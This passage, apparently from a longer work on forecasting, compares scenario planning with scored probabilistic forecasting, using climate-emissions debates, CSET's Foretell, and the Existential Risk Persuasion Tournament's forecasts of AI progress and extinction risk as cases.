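One reason for the rule is that assigning probabilities requires a complete list of possible outcomes. In the 1970s and 1980s, Shell's planners thought no one could write such a list for a period of decades, so they avoided probabilities, apart from calculations like Wack's about the three miracles.

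Another reason is that probabilities based on how often similar things have happened are a poor guide to a future unlike the past. Defenders of Delphi think it avoids this problem because panelists give their personal degrees of belief instead. Derbyshire (2017), in *The siren call of probability*, disagrees, because a person's beliefs also rest on what she knows today, while surprises come from what nobody knows yet. In Cambridge Econometrics' *The tyranny of the present and how to avoid it*, he advises planners not to rely exclusively on probabilities. Scenario planners can't claim to have solved the problem, though. *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* finds fundamental weaknesses in expert judgement, statistics, Delphi and prediction markets, and judges scenario planning problematic too.

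Some scenario planners have always used numbers. In cross-impact analysis, which Gordon and Helmer devised in the 1960s, experts estimate how likely each event is and how much it would change the chances of the others. Suppose a country has a 40% chance of adopting a carbon tax by 2035, and that its last coal plant has a 70% chance of closing by then with the tax and 20% without it. The four combinations then have these probabilities:

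| | Coal ends | Coal survives |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | 28% | 12% |
| No carbon tax | 12% | 48% |

The scenarios' probabilities add up to 100%, and a planner could write a story for each scenario. The 28% for a tax and no coal is the combined probability of every future that fits that description. A story in which the tax passes after a heatwave topples the government is much less likely, because each added detail lowers the odds. A scenario can therefore carry a probability if it stands for a clearly defined group of futures.

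Most published scenario sets don't cover every possible future. Planners who cross two uncertainties usually take the extreme values of each, so their four stories leave out everything in between. The real future may well fall there, so planners are right not to assign the four stories probabilities that add up to 100%. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, think the choice between plausibility and probability has divided schools of scenario planning unproductively, and they propose combining the two in various ways. Their proposal is tentative and conceptual, and they did not test it.

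### Plausible, probable or surprising

If plausibility frees people from thinking about likelihood, they should imagine a wider range of futures when asked for plausible ones than when asked for probable ones. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested this online with 264 university graduates. Participants studied diagrams of the causes of British house prices and English deaths from COVID-19, and saw the figures for August 2021. They then gave a high and a low value for a date in 2022. The instructions asked for "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" values, depending on the group.

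For house prices, which started from a median of £264,244, the average gap between the high and low values was about £76,000 for "probable", £91,000 for "plausible" and £193,000 for "surprising". The difference between "probable" and "plausible" was small and only just statistically significant. For COVID-19 deaths, that difference was not significant, but "surprising" again produced wider ranges than the other two.

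A planner who asks for plausible outcomes therefore seems to get roughly what people think is probable, without a numerical probability. Derbyshire and colleagues recommend asking for surprising outcomes. That widens the range, but people asked for a surprising house price will name an unusual one, and the experiment did not check whose ranges contained the true values. The participants also worked alone for about 20 minutes, whereas a real exercise can bring specialists together for days.

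Derbyshire has since looked for a replacement for probability in the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle, which he defends in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* (2026). Shackle rated each outcome by how surprised a person would be if it happened. Several rival outcomes can all be rated zero, so adding a new one doesn't change the ratings of the others. Tetlock's experts, whose probabilities for Canada's future added up to 158%, would not have broken any rule under Shackle's system. But two outcomes rated zero might have chances of 5% and 60%, and a government deciding how much to spend on each would want to know which was more likely.

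### Forty scenarios without odds

Climate researchers have long argued about whether scenarios can carry probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions up to 2100 in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. The scenarios came from six computer models and a wide range of assumptions about what drives emissions. The report held that nobody could say how likely any of them was. According to the report, some uncertainty comes from factors researchers leave out because they don't know about them, and nobody can quantify that uncertainty, even in principle.

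The Stanford climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in May 2001. His paper *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* argued that people must assess how likely global warming is before they can combat it. Those who wanted probabilities also thought that good decisions depend on them, and that politicians would invent estimates to suit themselves if experts supplied none.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the IPCC scenarios, replied in July. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* they wanted research on all the potential outcomes, with no attempt to "guess which is likeliest to occur". Robert Lempert of RAND, Nakicenovic and two others gave fuller reasons in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004). They accept probabilities for some physical quantities. For example, researchers can estimate how strongly the climate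 responds to greenhouse gases by comparing a model's results with temperatures since 1856.

Emissions are harder to assign probabilities to, because they depend on interacting social and economic forces that can change over a century. The 21st century may differ from the 20th as much as the 20th did from the 19th. Lempert and colleagues also doubted that official probabilities would keep politics out, since decision-makers tend to believe the experts whose numbers fit their own values.

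Schneider's side had predicted what users would do without probabilities, and it was right within weeks. Later that July, climate scientists who needed a range for warming by 2100 published one that treated 35 of the emissions scenarios as equally likely, because the IPCC had given them no probabilities. Equal weights favor whichever kind of future happens to have the most scenarios. If 25 of the 35 had been variations on a low-emissions future, low emissions would have had a 71% chance without anyone arguing that it was that likely.

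Others deliberately supplied the missing probabilities. Webster and colleagues (2002) built emissions scenarios that included them, and Schneider later followed his own advice in *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways* (2005), written with Mastrandrea.

### Business as usual

The IPCC's later reports used a new set of pathways. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the extra 8.5 watts of heating per square metre of the Earth's surface that it reaches by 2100. Many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual", which implied that it was likely, although the scenario came with no estimate of its likelihood.

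In January 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that it was misleading to call the RCP8.5 emissions scenario "business as usual". They considered it a highly unlikely worst case, and wanted the IPCC to concentrate on pathways that lead to about 3°C of warming by 2100. They also asked for a best-estimate probability for every emissions scenario because, as Schneider had argued earlier, users will otherwise make up their own.

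Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020), in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, agreed that RCP8.5 was not among the most likely pathways, but rejected assigning the pathways a single set of probabilities. They had coastal defences in mind. A sea wall can take decades to plan and stand for more than 50 years, and nobody knows how far the sea will rise after 2050. An engineer who designs only for the likely range may face an expensive correction if the actual rise falls outside it.

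The two sides were advising different people. An economist estimating the damage to expect from climate change would be badly wrong to treat RCP8.5 as business as usual, but an engineer protecting a port needs to know whether the port would survive it. Both are better off knowing that the pathway is unlikely, and by 2020 even the opponents of probabilities were willing to say so. The IPCC's 2021 report similarly attached no probabilities to its scenarios, but noted that developments in the energy sector had made very high emissions unlikely.

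### Plans that work without an agreed number

Lawrence and colleagues defended a third position, robust decision making, which Lempert and others at RAND had developed. It applies to what they call deep uncertainty, where the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are or which results matter most.

In the usual "predict then act" approach, experts estimate the probabilities, and analysts then choose the policy with the best expected result. Robust decision making starts with the policies. A computer generates many plausible scenarios, each combining one guess about how the world works with one possible strategy. Analysts look for strategies that do reasonably well in most scenarios compared with the alternatives. Then they search for the scenarios in which the best candidate fails and for a cheap way to hedge against them. They consider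 probability last, asking how likely the bad scenarios would have to be before a different strategy made more sense.

Consider a coastal town that can choose between three walls, with invented costs that include any flood damage:

| | Sea rises slowly | Sea rises fast |
|---|---|---|
| Low wall | £10 million | £110 million |
| High wall | £30 million | £30 million |
| Low wall with foundations for raising it later | £14 million | £32 million |

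If p is the chance that the sea rises fast, the average costs in millions are 10 + 100p for the low wall, 30 for the high wall and 14 + 18p for the wall that can grow. The low wall is cheapest only if p is below about 5%, and the high wall only if p is above about 89%. Residents who put the chance at 10% and neighbours who put it at 80% can therefore agree on the wall that can grow.

Probability still matters, since the residents must believe that p is above 5%. If the ground were too soft for the adaptable wall, the town would have to decide whether p was above or below 20%, and forecasters could then be very useful. Lempert and colleagues concede that predicting first probably works better when there are few ways to hedge, or when scientists can define the boundaries of the problem.

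They also admit that their method is subjective. The analysts choose the models, the range of assumptions and the strategies. An analyst who leaves out fast sea-level rise as implausible will find the low wall robust. So judgements of plausibility, which people find hard to separate from probability, still determine which futures the computer examines.

The method can at least reduce the number of probabilities experts have to argue about. In a 2002 study of how fast to cut emissions, Lempert and Michael Schlesinger found that, of the dozens of uncertainties they examined, only two made much difference to the best near-term policy: the chance of drastic climate damage and the chance of a highly variable climate.

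Someone in the town must also decide when to raise the wall. Lawrence and colleagues recommend choosing signals to monitor and setting trigger points in advance, such as a certain rise in local sea level. A tournament forecaster could estimate the probability of reaching a trigger point within five years.

### Looking for signs of 2050

Peter Scoblic, a foresight consultant and former magazine editor, worked out with Tetlock how to use short-term forecasts of this kind to judge long-term scenarios. Their article *A Better Crystal Ball*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2020, argues that scenarios cover too much of the future to guide a decision, while forecasts cover too little.

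Their method starts with a set of contrasting scenarios. They take their example from a 2020 RAND report on Chinese strategy, which described four versions of China in 2050. "Triumphant China" dominates most areas of world affairs, "Ascendant China" is the leading power in Asia and some other regions, "Stagnant China" has low growth and social unrest, and "Imploding China" faces a crisis that threatens its existence.

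Analysts then write a cluster of short-term questions for each scenario, about events that would be early signs of it. Each question must pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will I fall in love?" fails, but "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes. For "Triumphant China", Scoblic and Tetlock suggested asking whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its global television network would have more weekly viewers in Africa than Voice of America.

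Forecasters answer the questions with probabilities, and organisers score them as the outcomes become known. The analysts check whether the outcomes and the remaining forecasts point the same way, then revise the scenarios and write new questions. If the chance of China taking Itu Aba rose from 10% to 20%, that would be useful to the US Navy immediately. That change alone should not settle whether China will be triumphant, but if forecasts for a whole cluster of questions moved in one direction, they might justify a change in American strategy.

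Scoblic and Tetlock give no formula for that last step, but Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, shows what it involves. Suppose an analyst starts with a 25% chance that China is on the "Triumphant" path. She thinks growth above 5% in 2023 has an 80% chance on that path and a 40% chance otherwise. If growth passes 5%, the chance of the "Triumphant" path becomes

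0.25 × 0.80 / (0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.40) = 0.40

and if it doesn't, the chance falls to 10%. She can also act before the answer arrives. If good forecasters put the chance of growth above 5% at 70%, her estimate should already be 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.10, or 31%.

She would have learned much less from Scoblic and Tetlock's actual threshold of 10% growth. If growth that fast has a 10% chance on the "Triumphant" path and a 1% chance otherwise, a "yes" would raise her estimate for that path from 25% to 77%, but a "no" would lower it only to 23%. China's official growth rate for 2023 was 5.2%, so the answer was no. Even for a dramatic scenario, it is usually better to ask about something that could easily go either way.

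Related questions can also lead the analyst to count some of the same evidence twice. If she asks the same thing about 2024, gets another yes and treats the two answers as independent, her probability rises from 40% to 57%. That is too high, because fast growth in one year makes it more likely in the next. In an interview for Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move*, Scoblic warns about correlated questions and about looking for the wrong signs.

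He has reason to worry about the signs, because analysts who expect a scenario tend to notice evidence for it. Intelligence agencies have long kept lists of warning signs, such as large troop movements. A study of almost two million State Department cables from the 1970s found that American diplomats were often bad at judging which events would matter historically. Scoblic and Tetlock use this finding to argue for precise and varied questions, but it also counts against their argument, because somebody still has to choose the questions. Tournament scores can show whether forecasters were right about growth in 2023, but not whether growth in 2023 is evidence about 2050. Nobody can score the 80% and 40% in the example for decades, and even in 2050 people may disagree about whether China is triumphant.

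*Foresight*, a journal for business forecasters (not the academic journal of the same name), reprinted the article in 2021 with six commentaries. Several commentators doubted that the two approaches could be combined under deep uncertainty, because uncertainty, unlike risk, perhaps cannot be quantified. Steve Morlidge titled his piece after that distinction, and Mike Tremblay called his "Uncertainty Is the Human Condition". Others wrote about scenarios with probabilities in finance and in supply and demand planning, where forecasters can often measure their errors quickly. In their rejoinder, Tetlock and Scoblic still held that the best approach combines both methods, since each has its strengths.

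The commentators' distinction is a stronger objection to the link to 2050 than to the short-term questions, because a forecaster can estimate China's growth rate next year without quantifying the whole of its future.

### Georgetown tries it

By then, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had started a version of the method. In June 2020 it launched Foretell, a forecasting website based on an earlier proposal by Tetlock. The site soon had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes how CSET used Foretell to choose between scenarios for technology and security in 2025.

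They combined two uncertainties, whether tensions between the United States and China would rise and whether the American AI industry would boom. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", tensions rise, the industry booms, and the Pentagon and AI companies are deeply divided. In "Virtually Integrated", tensions ease and the industry booms with a remote, global workforce. In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions rise while the industry declines and comes to depend on defence money. They dropped the fourth combination because experts told them it was unlikely, so they had already made one judgement of probability before the forecasting began.

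Page and colleagues then broke each scenario into the trends that would precede it and chose statistics to represent each trend. For tensions, they used trade between the two countries, visas for Chinese visitors with exceptional abilities, American opinion of China and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace. The crowd forecast each statistic, and a computer projected it from past data. They divided the gap between the forecast and the projection by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval to get a "trend departure", a measure of surprise.

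In 2019, for example, trade was $109 billion below the projection, and the interval was $71 billion wide, giving a departure of 1.5. For 2021 the crowd expected $505 billion, which was $142 billion below the projection. The interval had widened to $156 billion because 2019 had been so unusual, so the departure was only 0.9. Averaging the four statistics for tensions gave 0.6. These were the results for all the trends:

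| Trend | Departure | Scenarios that the result favours |
|---|---|---|
| US–China tensions | 0.6 | Tense Economic-Security Balance, Domestic & Securitized |
| Pentagon investment in AI research | 0.2 | Tense Economic-Security Balance, Domestic & Securitized |
| Commercial investment in AI research | 0.2 | Tense Economic-Security Balance, Virtually Integrated |
| Migration of skilled workers | −0.3 | Domestic & Securitized |
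| Remote technology jobs | 5.2 | Virtually Integrated |

Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were nearly level, with "Tense Economic-Security Balance" slightly ahead. Yet the largest departure by far, for remote jobs, favoured "Virtually Integrated". That scenario would easily have had the highest total if they had added up the numbers for each one. They did not, because they thought a total would magnify any errors in choosing and weighting the trends. They were probably right, since the figure for remote jobs came from one statistic in the first year of a pandemic. But the ranking therefore depended on their judgement rather than on the forecasts.

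They leaned the right way on the two uncertainties they had crossed. By 2025 the United States and China were in a tariff war and the AI industry was booming. But the crowd's trade forecast was far too low. US government figures put trade in goods with China at about $657 billion in 2021, compared with forecasts of $505 billion from the crowd and $647 billion from the computer. Trade was also a poor measure of tension, since few people would say that relations improved that year. Page and colleagues had warned about this gap between what forecasters can measure and what policymakers want to know.

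One miss isn't enough to tell whether the crowd could spot breaks in a trend. CSET's *Crowd outperforms projections from historical data in early results* reports that result for the first 16 questions of this type to resolve. Some of those questions stayed open during the period they covered, so forecasters may have seen part of the answer. The researchers planned to close later questions sooner.

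CSET also tried the method on a question with no scenarios, the future of the Pentagon's relationship with Silicon Valley. According to CSET, staff interviewed people with a stake in it, broke the question into parts that could be forecast, and collected forecasts from the interviewees and the crowd. People who disagree about the overall question can then find out which parts they disagree about.

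### Three homes and a closure

CSET records that Foretell became part of INFER, a larger programme to support government decisions, in January 2022. A University of Maryland research laboratory ran INFER with the company Cultivate Labs, using seed money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. In February 2024 RAND and Cultivate Labs formed a partnership to rebrand INFER. That September RAND, which had published both Delphi and an attack on it, launched INFER as the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting tournament. In December 2024, and again in May 2025, RAND said it wanted to make this the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on American policy questions.

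The initiative has since closed. According to RAND's archive of the platform, 3,433 forecasters made 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions over seven seasons. RAND scored 298 of the questions. Forecasters also wrote 183,752 explanations, about nine for every ten forecasts. These would have been the best place to look for reasons why a short-term event mattered to a larger question, but the archive's description lists only the questions, their outcomes, the crowd's forecasts and the accuracy rankings.

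RAND's archive gives no reason or date for the closure. The intelligence agencies' prediction market had ended in 2020 when its money ran out, but there is no evidence that the same thing happened here. Forecasters made almost 60 forecasts each on average, which doesn't suggest a lack of interest on their part. These numbers don't show whether policymakers used the results.

RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) still recommends that intelligence analysts use scored forecasting to supplement scenario planning and their other methods. A full test of Scoblic and Tetlock's idea would need an organisation willing to keep asking questions about China until 2050. The platform that came closest had three host organisations in its first five years.

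## How well have scored forecasts anticipated AI?

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Participants estimated the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100, which nobody will ever be able to score. They also answered short-range questions, some of which have now resolved. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the short-range AI questions were a hard test.

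### Four months of argument

About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other threats. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first made forecasts alone, then joined an online group made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists. The merged groups debated the questions again, and each member submitted new forecasts. The institute offered prizes for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy.

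The table shows median probabilities for 2100. The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the third from *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

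A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of people died within five years. Extinction included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The two groups' forecasts were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI.

The medians hide large differences within each group. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that a quarter of the AI experts gave extinction from AI a chance of 12% or more, and another quarter 0.25% or less. The least worried quarter of the experts gave it a lower chance than the median superforecaster did.

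Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that debate barely narrowed the gap between the two sides in four months. They would find this puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result could embarrass them. Two findings fit this explanation. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

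Participants who commented on the institute's announcement gave more ordinary reasons. One recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time the participant had forgotten the question, and that most teammates were known only by anonymous usernames. Another wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. Among the specialists, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and those who took part were not a typical sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Part of the gap between the two groups may therefore reflect their social circles rather than their expertise.

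The answer format may also matter. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee thought the format had probably affected the tournament's participants less, since they were used to probabilities or already had views. But nobody had tested this on them, and a much smaller effect than the public's could account for a gap between 0.38% and 3%.

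### A gold medal that almost nobody expected

By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions had resolved, and the institute scored them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four were about AI's performance on tests. MATH contains competition-style mathematics problems, MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts. The fourth question asked when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students, which happened in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

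| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. On the medal question, the specialists gave the outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour, but this overstates the evidence because all four outcomes reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. The evidence is closer to what a single question provides, between 2 and 4 to 1.

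*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier exercise, run by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters also greatly underestimated future scores on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year the AI experts had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

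Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The specialists did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The specialists also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. The AI and climate specialists were different people, but both groups expected faster progress in their own field than the superforecasters did, and only the AI specialists were right.

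Individual participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Tetlock's political experts had struggled to beat the same kind of rule twenty years earlier.

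The institute compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks, hoping to learn whose views on the distant future to trust. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were not reliably more or less worried than the others. With only 38 questions, the comparison could have missed a modest relationship.

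Forecasters with excellent records have also disagreed elsewhere. Samotsvety, a small team with strong results in public forecasting competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by then at 2.13%. The definitions differ, but probably not by enough to explain a twelvefold gap.

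### The dates move closer

The institute's monthly panel has tracked changes in these opinions since it began in June 2025. Panelists don't debate one another. Murphy and colleagues report that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys. The panel's superforecasters mostly earned that name by forecasting geopolitics, not AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April and May 2026 survey on artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AGI counts as existing when more than half of the panel agrees that it does. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100. If it does happen, the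 median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

Readers who see only "2050" may think experts give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then. Multiplying 80% by one half gives about 40%, though combining medians this way is only approximate.

In 2022 the superforecasters had seemed much more doubtful. In a survey after the tournament, they put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%. They put the chance of transformative AI by then, meaning world output growing by more than 15% in a single year, at 3.75%. Yet in the tournament itself they had given "advanced AI" a 50% chance of existing by 2060, so their answers clearly depended heavily on the wording of the question. The 2022 definition of AGI required AI to substitute fully for human labour, apparently including physical work. Part of the shift since then therefore comes from an easier definition.

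The rest looks like a real change of mind. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, whose forecasts of AI benchmarks had been less accurate, raised their average about twice as much.

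An average forecast can change just because different people answered, so *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks named individuals. Three researchers associated with the scenario *AI 2027* moved their dates for AGI later during 2025. Early in 2026, two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved theirs earlier.

Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task a model can complete 80% of the time, counting length in hours of human expert work. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, the best result had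 passed the public's forecast and come most of the way to the other two.

Mathematics was a bigger surprise. As Understanding AI reported in November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The panel's median expert had given AI only a 20% chance of helping substantially with a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, though that question has not resolved yet.

Forecasters have also been too optimistic about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. Forecasters expected the best score to rise from 72% to about 90% by the end of 2025, because scores usually climb quickly at that stage, but it ended the year closer to 80%. The article expresses doubt that faulty test questions held the scores down. In February 2026, however, OpenAI said that many of the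 tests it had audited rejected correct solutions (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026), so a forecast can be wrong about a benchmark score even if it is right about the models' abilities.

The most awkward result for the superforecasters was their forecast of when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test. In early 2026 the panel's answers ranged from 2028 to 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) presented the survey as evidence that superforecasters were not especially bullish on AI. In July 2026 the institute reported that AI models had reached parity. The straight trend line it had drawn in October 2025 was off by only a few months, so it again did better than the panel.

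Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It says that language models have not equalled superforecasters in a small sample of its client work, and that professional forecasters on Metaculus have beaten the models "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, objects that some of the test's questions come from prediction markets and that forecasters receive the market price along with the question. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026, 442 scored worse than that price, and none reliably beat it after Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median did not beat it either, so this objection weakens the test for both sides and does not show that the humans are ahead.

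### What a quiet century would show

Accuracy on benchmarks can't tell anyone whether the superforecasters' 0.38% or the AI experts' 3% is nearer the truth about extinction. Suppose that 2100 arrives and AI has not wiped out humanity. Someone who believed 0.38% had given that outcome a 99.62% chance, and someone who believed 3% had given it 97%. The evidence favours the lower estimate by

0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.027

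A reader who began undecided between the two would end up 50.7% confident in the lower one.

To favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1, the world would need n such results, all independent, where

1.027ⁿ = 20

which gives n ≈ 112. Humanity would have to face about 112 comparable and independent risks, on which the two groups disagreed in the same way, and survive them all. Even if 0.38% were the right figure for every one, there would be a 35% chance of at least one disaster along the way. One disaster would favour the higher estimate by 3 / 0.38, or about 8 to 1, and cancel out nearly 78 quiet results.

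Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by comparing two imaginary forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that an organiser would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored better on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score. The two differ only on the 1% of events whose true probability is below 1%, and only slightly on those.

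The estimate of a hundred million questions is higher than necessary because Narayanan and Kapoor assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the questions outweighs the small difference in skill. In a tournament, everyone answers the same questions and most of that luck cancels out. Telling the two forecasters apart with the logarithmic score would then take roughly 100,000 questions, or only about a thousand if every question concerned an event with a chance below 1%. An organiser could write a thousand such questions about dam failures, earthquakes and coups, but would still have to argue that skill at forecasting those events carried over to AI.

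Questions about milestones can show sooner which group forecasts better, but mainly if something surprising happens. One question, which resolves in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters said 1% and specialists said 9%. A yes would favour the specialists by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

### Scoring people on one another's answers

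The tournament's organisers knew they could not wait until 2100 to score its forecasts. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had proposed asking about early warning signs, with questions that would resolve within a few years. They had also proposed scoring forecasters on how well they predicted other forecasters' answers, which the organiser can check within days.

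In the second method, described in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), the organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, divides them into two separate groups and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all write zero, all copy 100 million from a quick search, or all do serious modelling and arrive at 500 million. In each case they would win the prize, because their answers match. But if Bob and Charlie know that one participant always does the serious work, and believe that anyone who does it will reach the same answer, their best strategy is to do the work too.

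In an experiment, people scored this way were as accurate on ordinary questions as people scored against real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a group that had no accuracy score. Karger, Monrad and colleagues then had superforecasters estimate how 13 American policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Ordinary scoring doesn't work for these estimates because nobody can observe the same country with and without a policy.

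The method depends on careful people converging, but the superforecasters and AI experts did not converge on the probability of extinction from AI. After four months, the superforecasters' median was 0.38% and the experts' was 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that extra effort makes forecasts more accurate when there is so little evidence. Because the institute has published the medians, a participant in the next tournament could earn a good score by looking them up.

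In the tournament, the people who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This is weak evidence for the lower figures, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally good at predicting the specialists' answers.

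The other remedy is a conditional question that resolves early. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a related pilot survey, in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up if AI systems achieved certain test results.

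Molly Hickman, who worked at the institute and then at Metaculus, illustrates the approach in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). A sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, and a worried person puts it at 10%. They consider a cyberattack in which AI helps to shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives this a 1% chance and would raise her estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand if it happened. The worried person gives it an 80% chance and would raise theirs only to 10.2%.

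Hickman's numbers also show how such questions can expose inconsistent beliefs. A 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already contributes

0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000

to the sceptic's overall risk, which is ten times the figure she started with. She must either raise her estimate or admit that the attack would alarm her less than she thought. The worried person is consistent as long as she would fall to 9.2% if there were no attack. Either way, the two would still be far apart after the question resolved. The institute's 22 participants had a similar problem, since much of their disagreement came from different views of how the world works.

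Conditional answers also show which part of a risk estimate depends on things that forecasters can check. After the tournament, the superforecasters who answered the follow-up survey had a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, and of 1% for extinction if AGI arrived by 2070. Their low overall figure therefore rested partly on thinking that AGI was unlikely to arrive by then. In 2026 the panel's superforecasters gave AGI about a 40% chance by 2047. If they still accepted the 1%, AGI arriving by 2047 would on its own contribute

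0.40 × 0.01 = 0.4%

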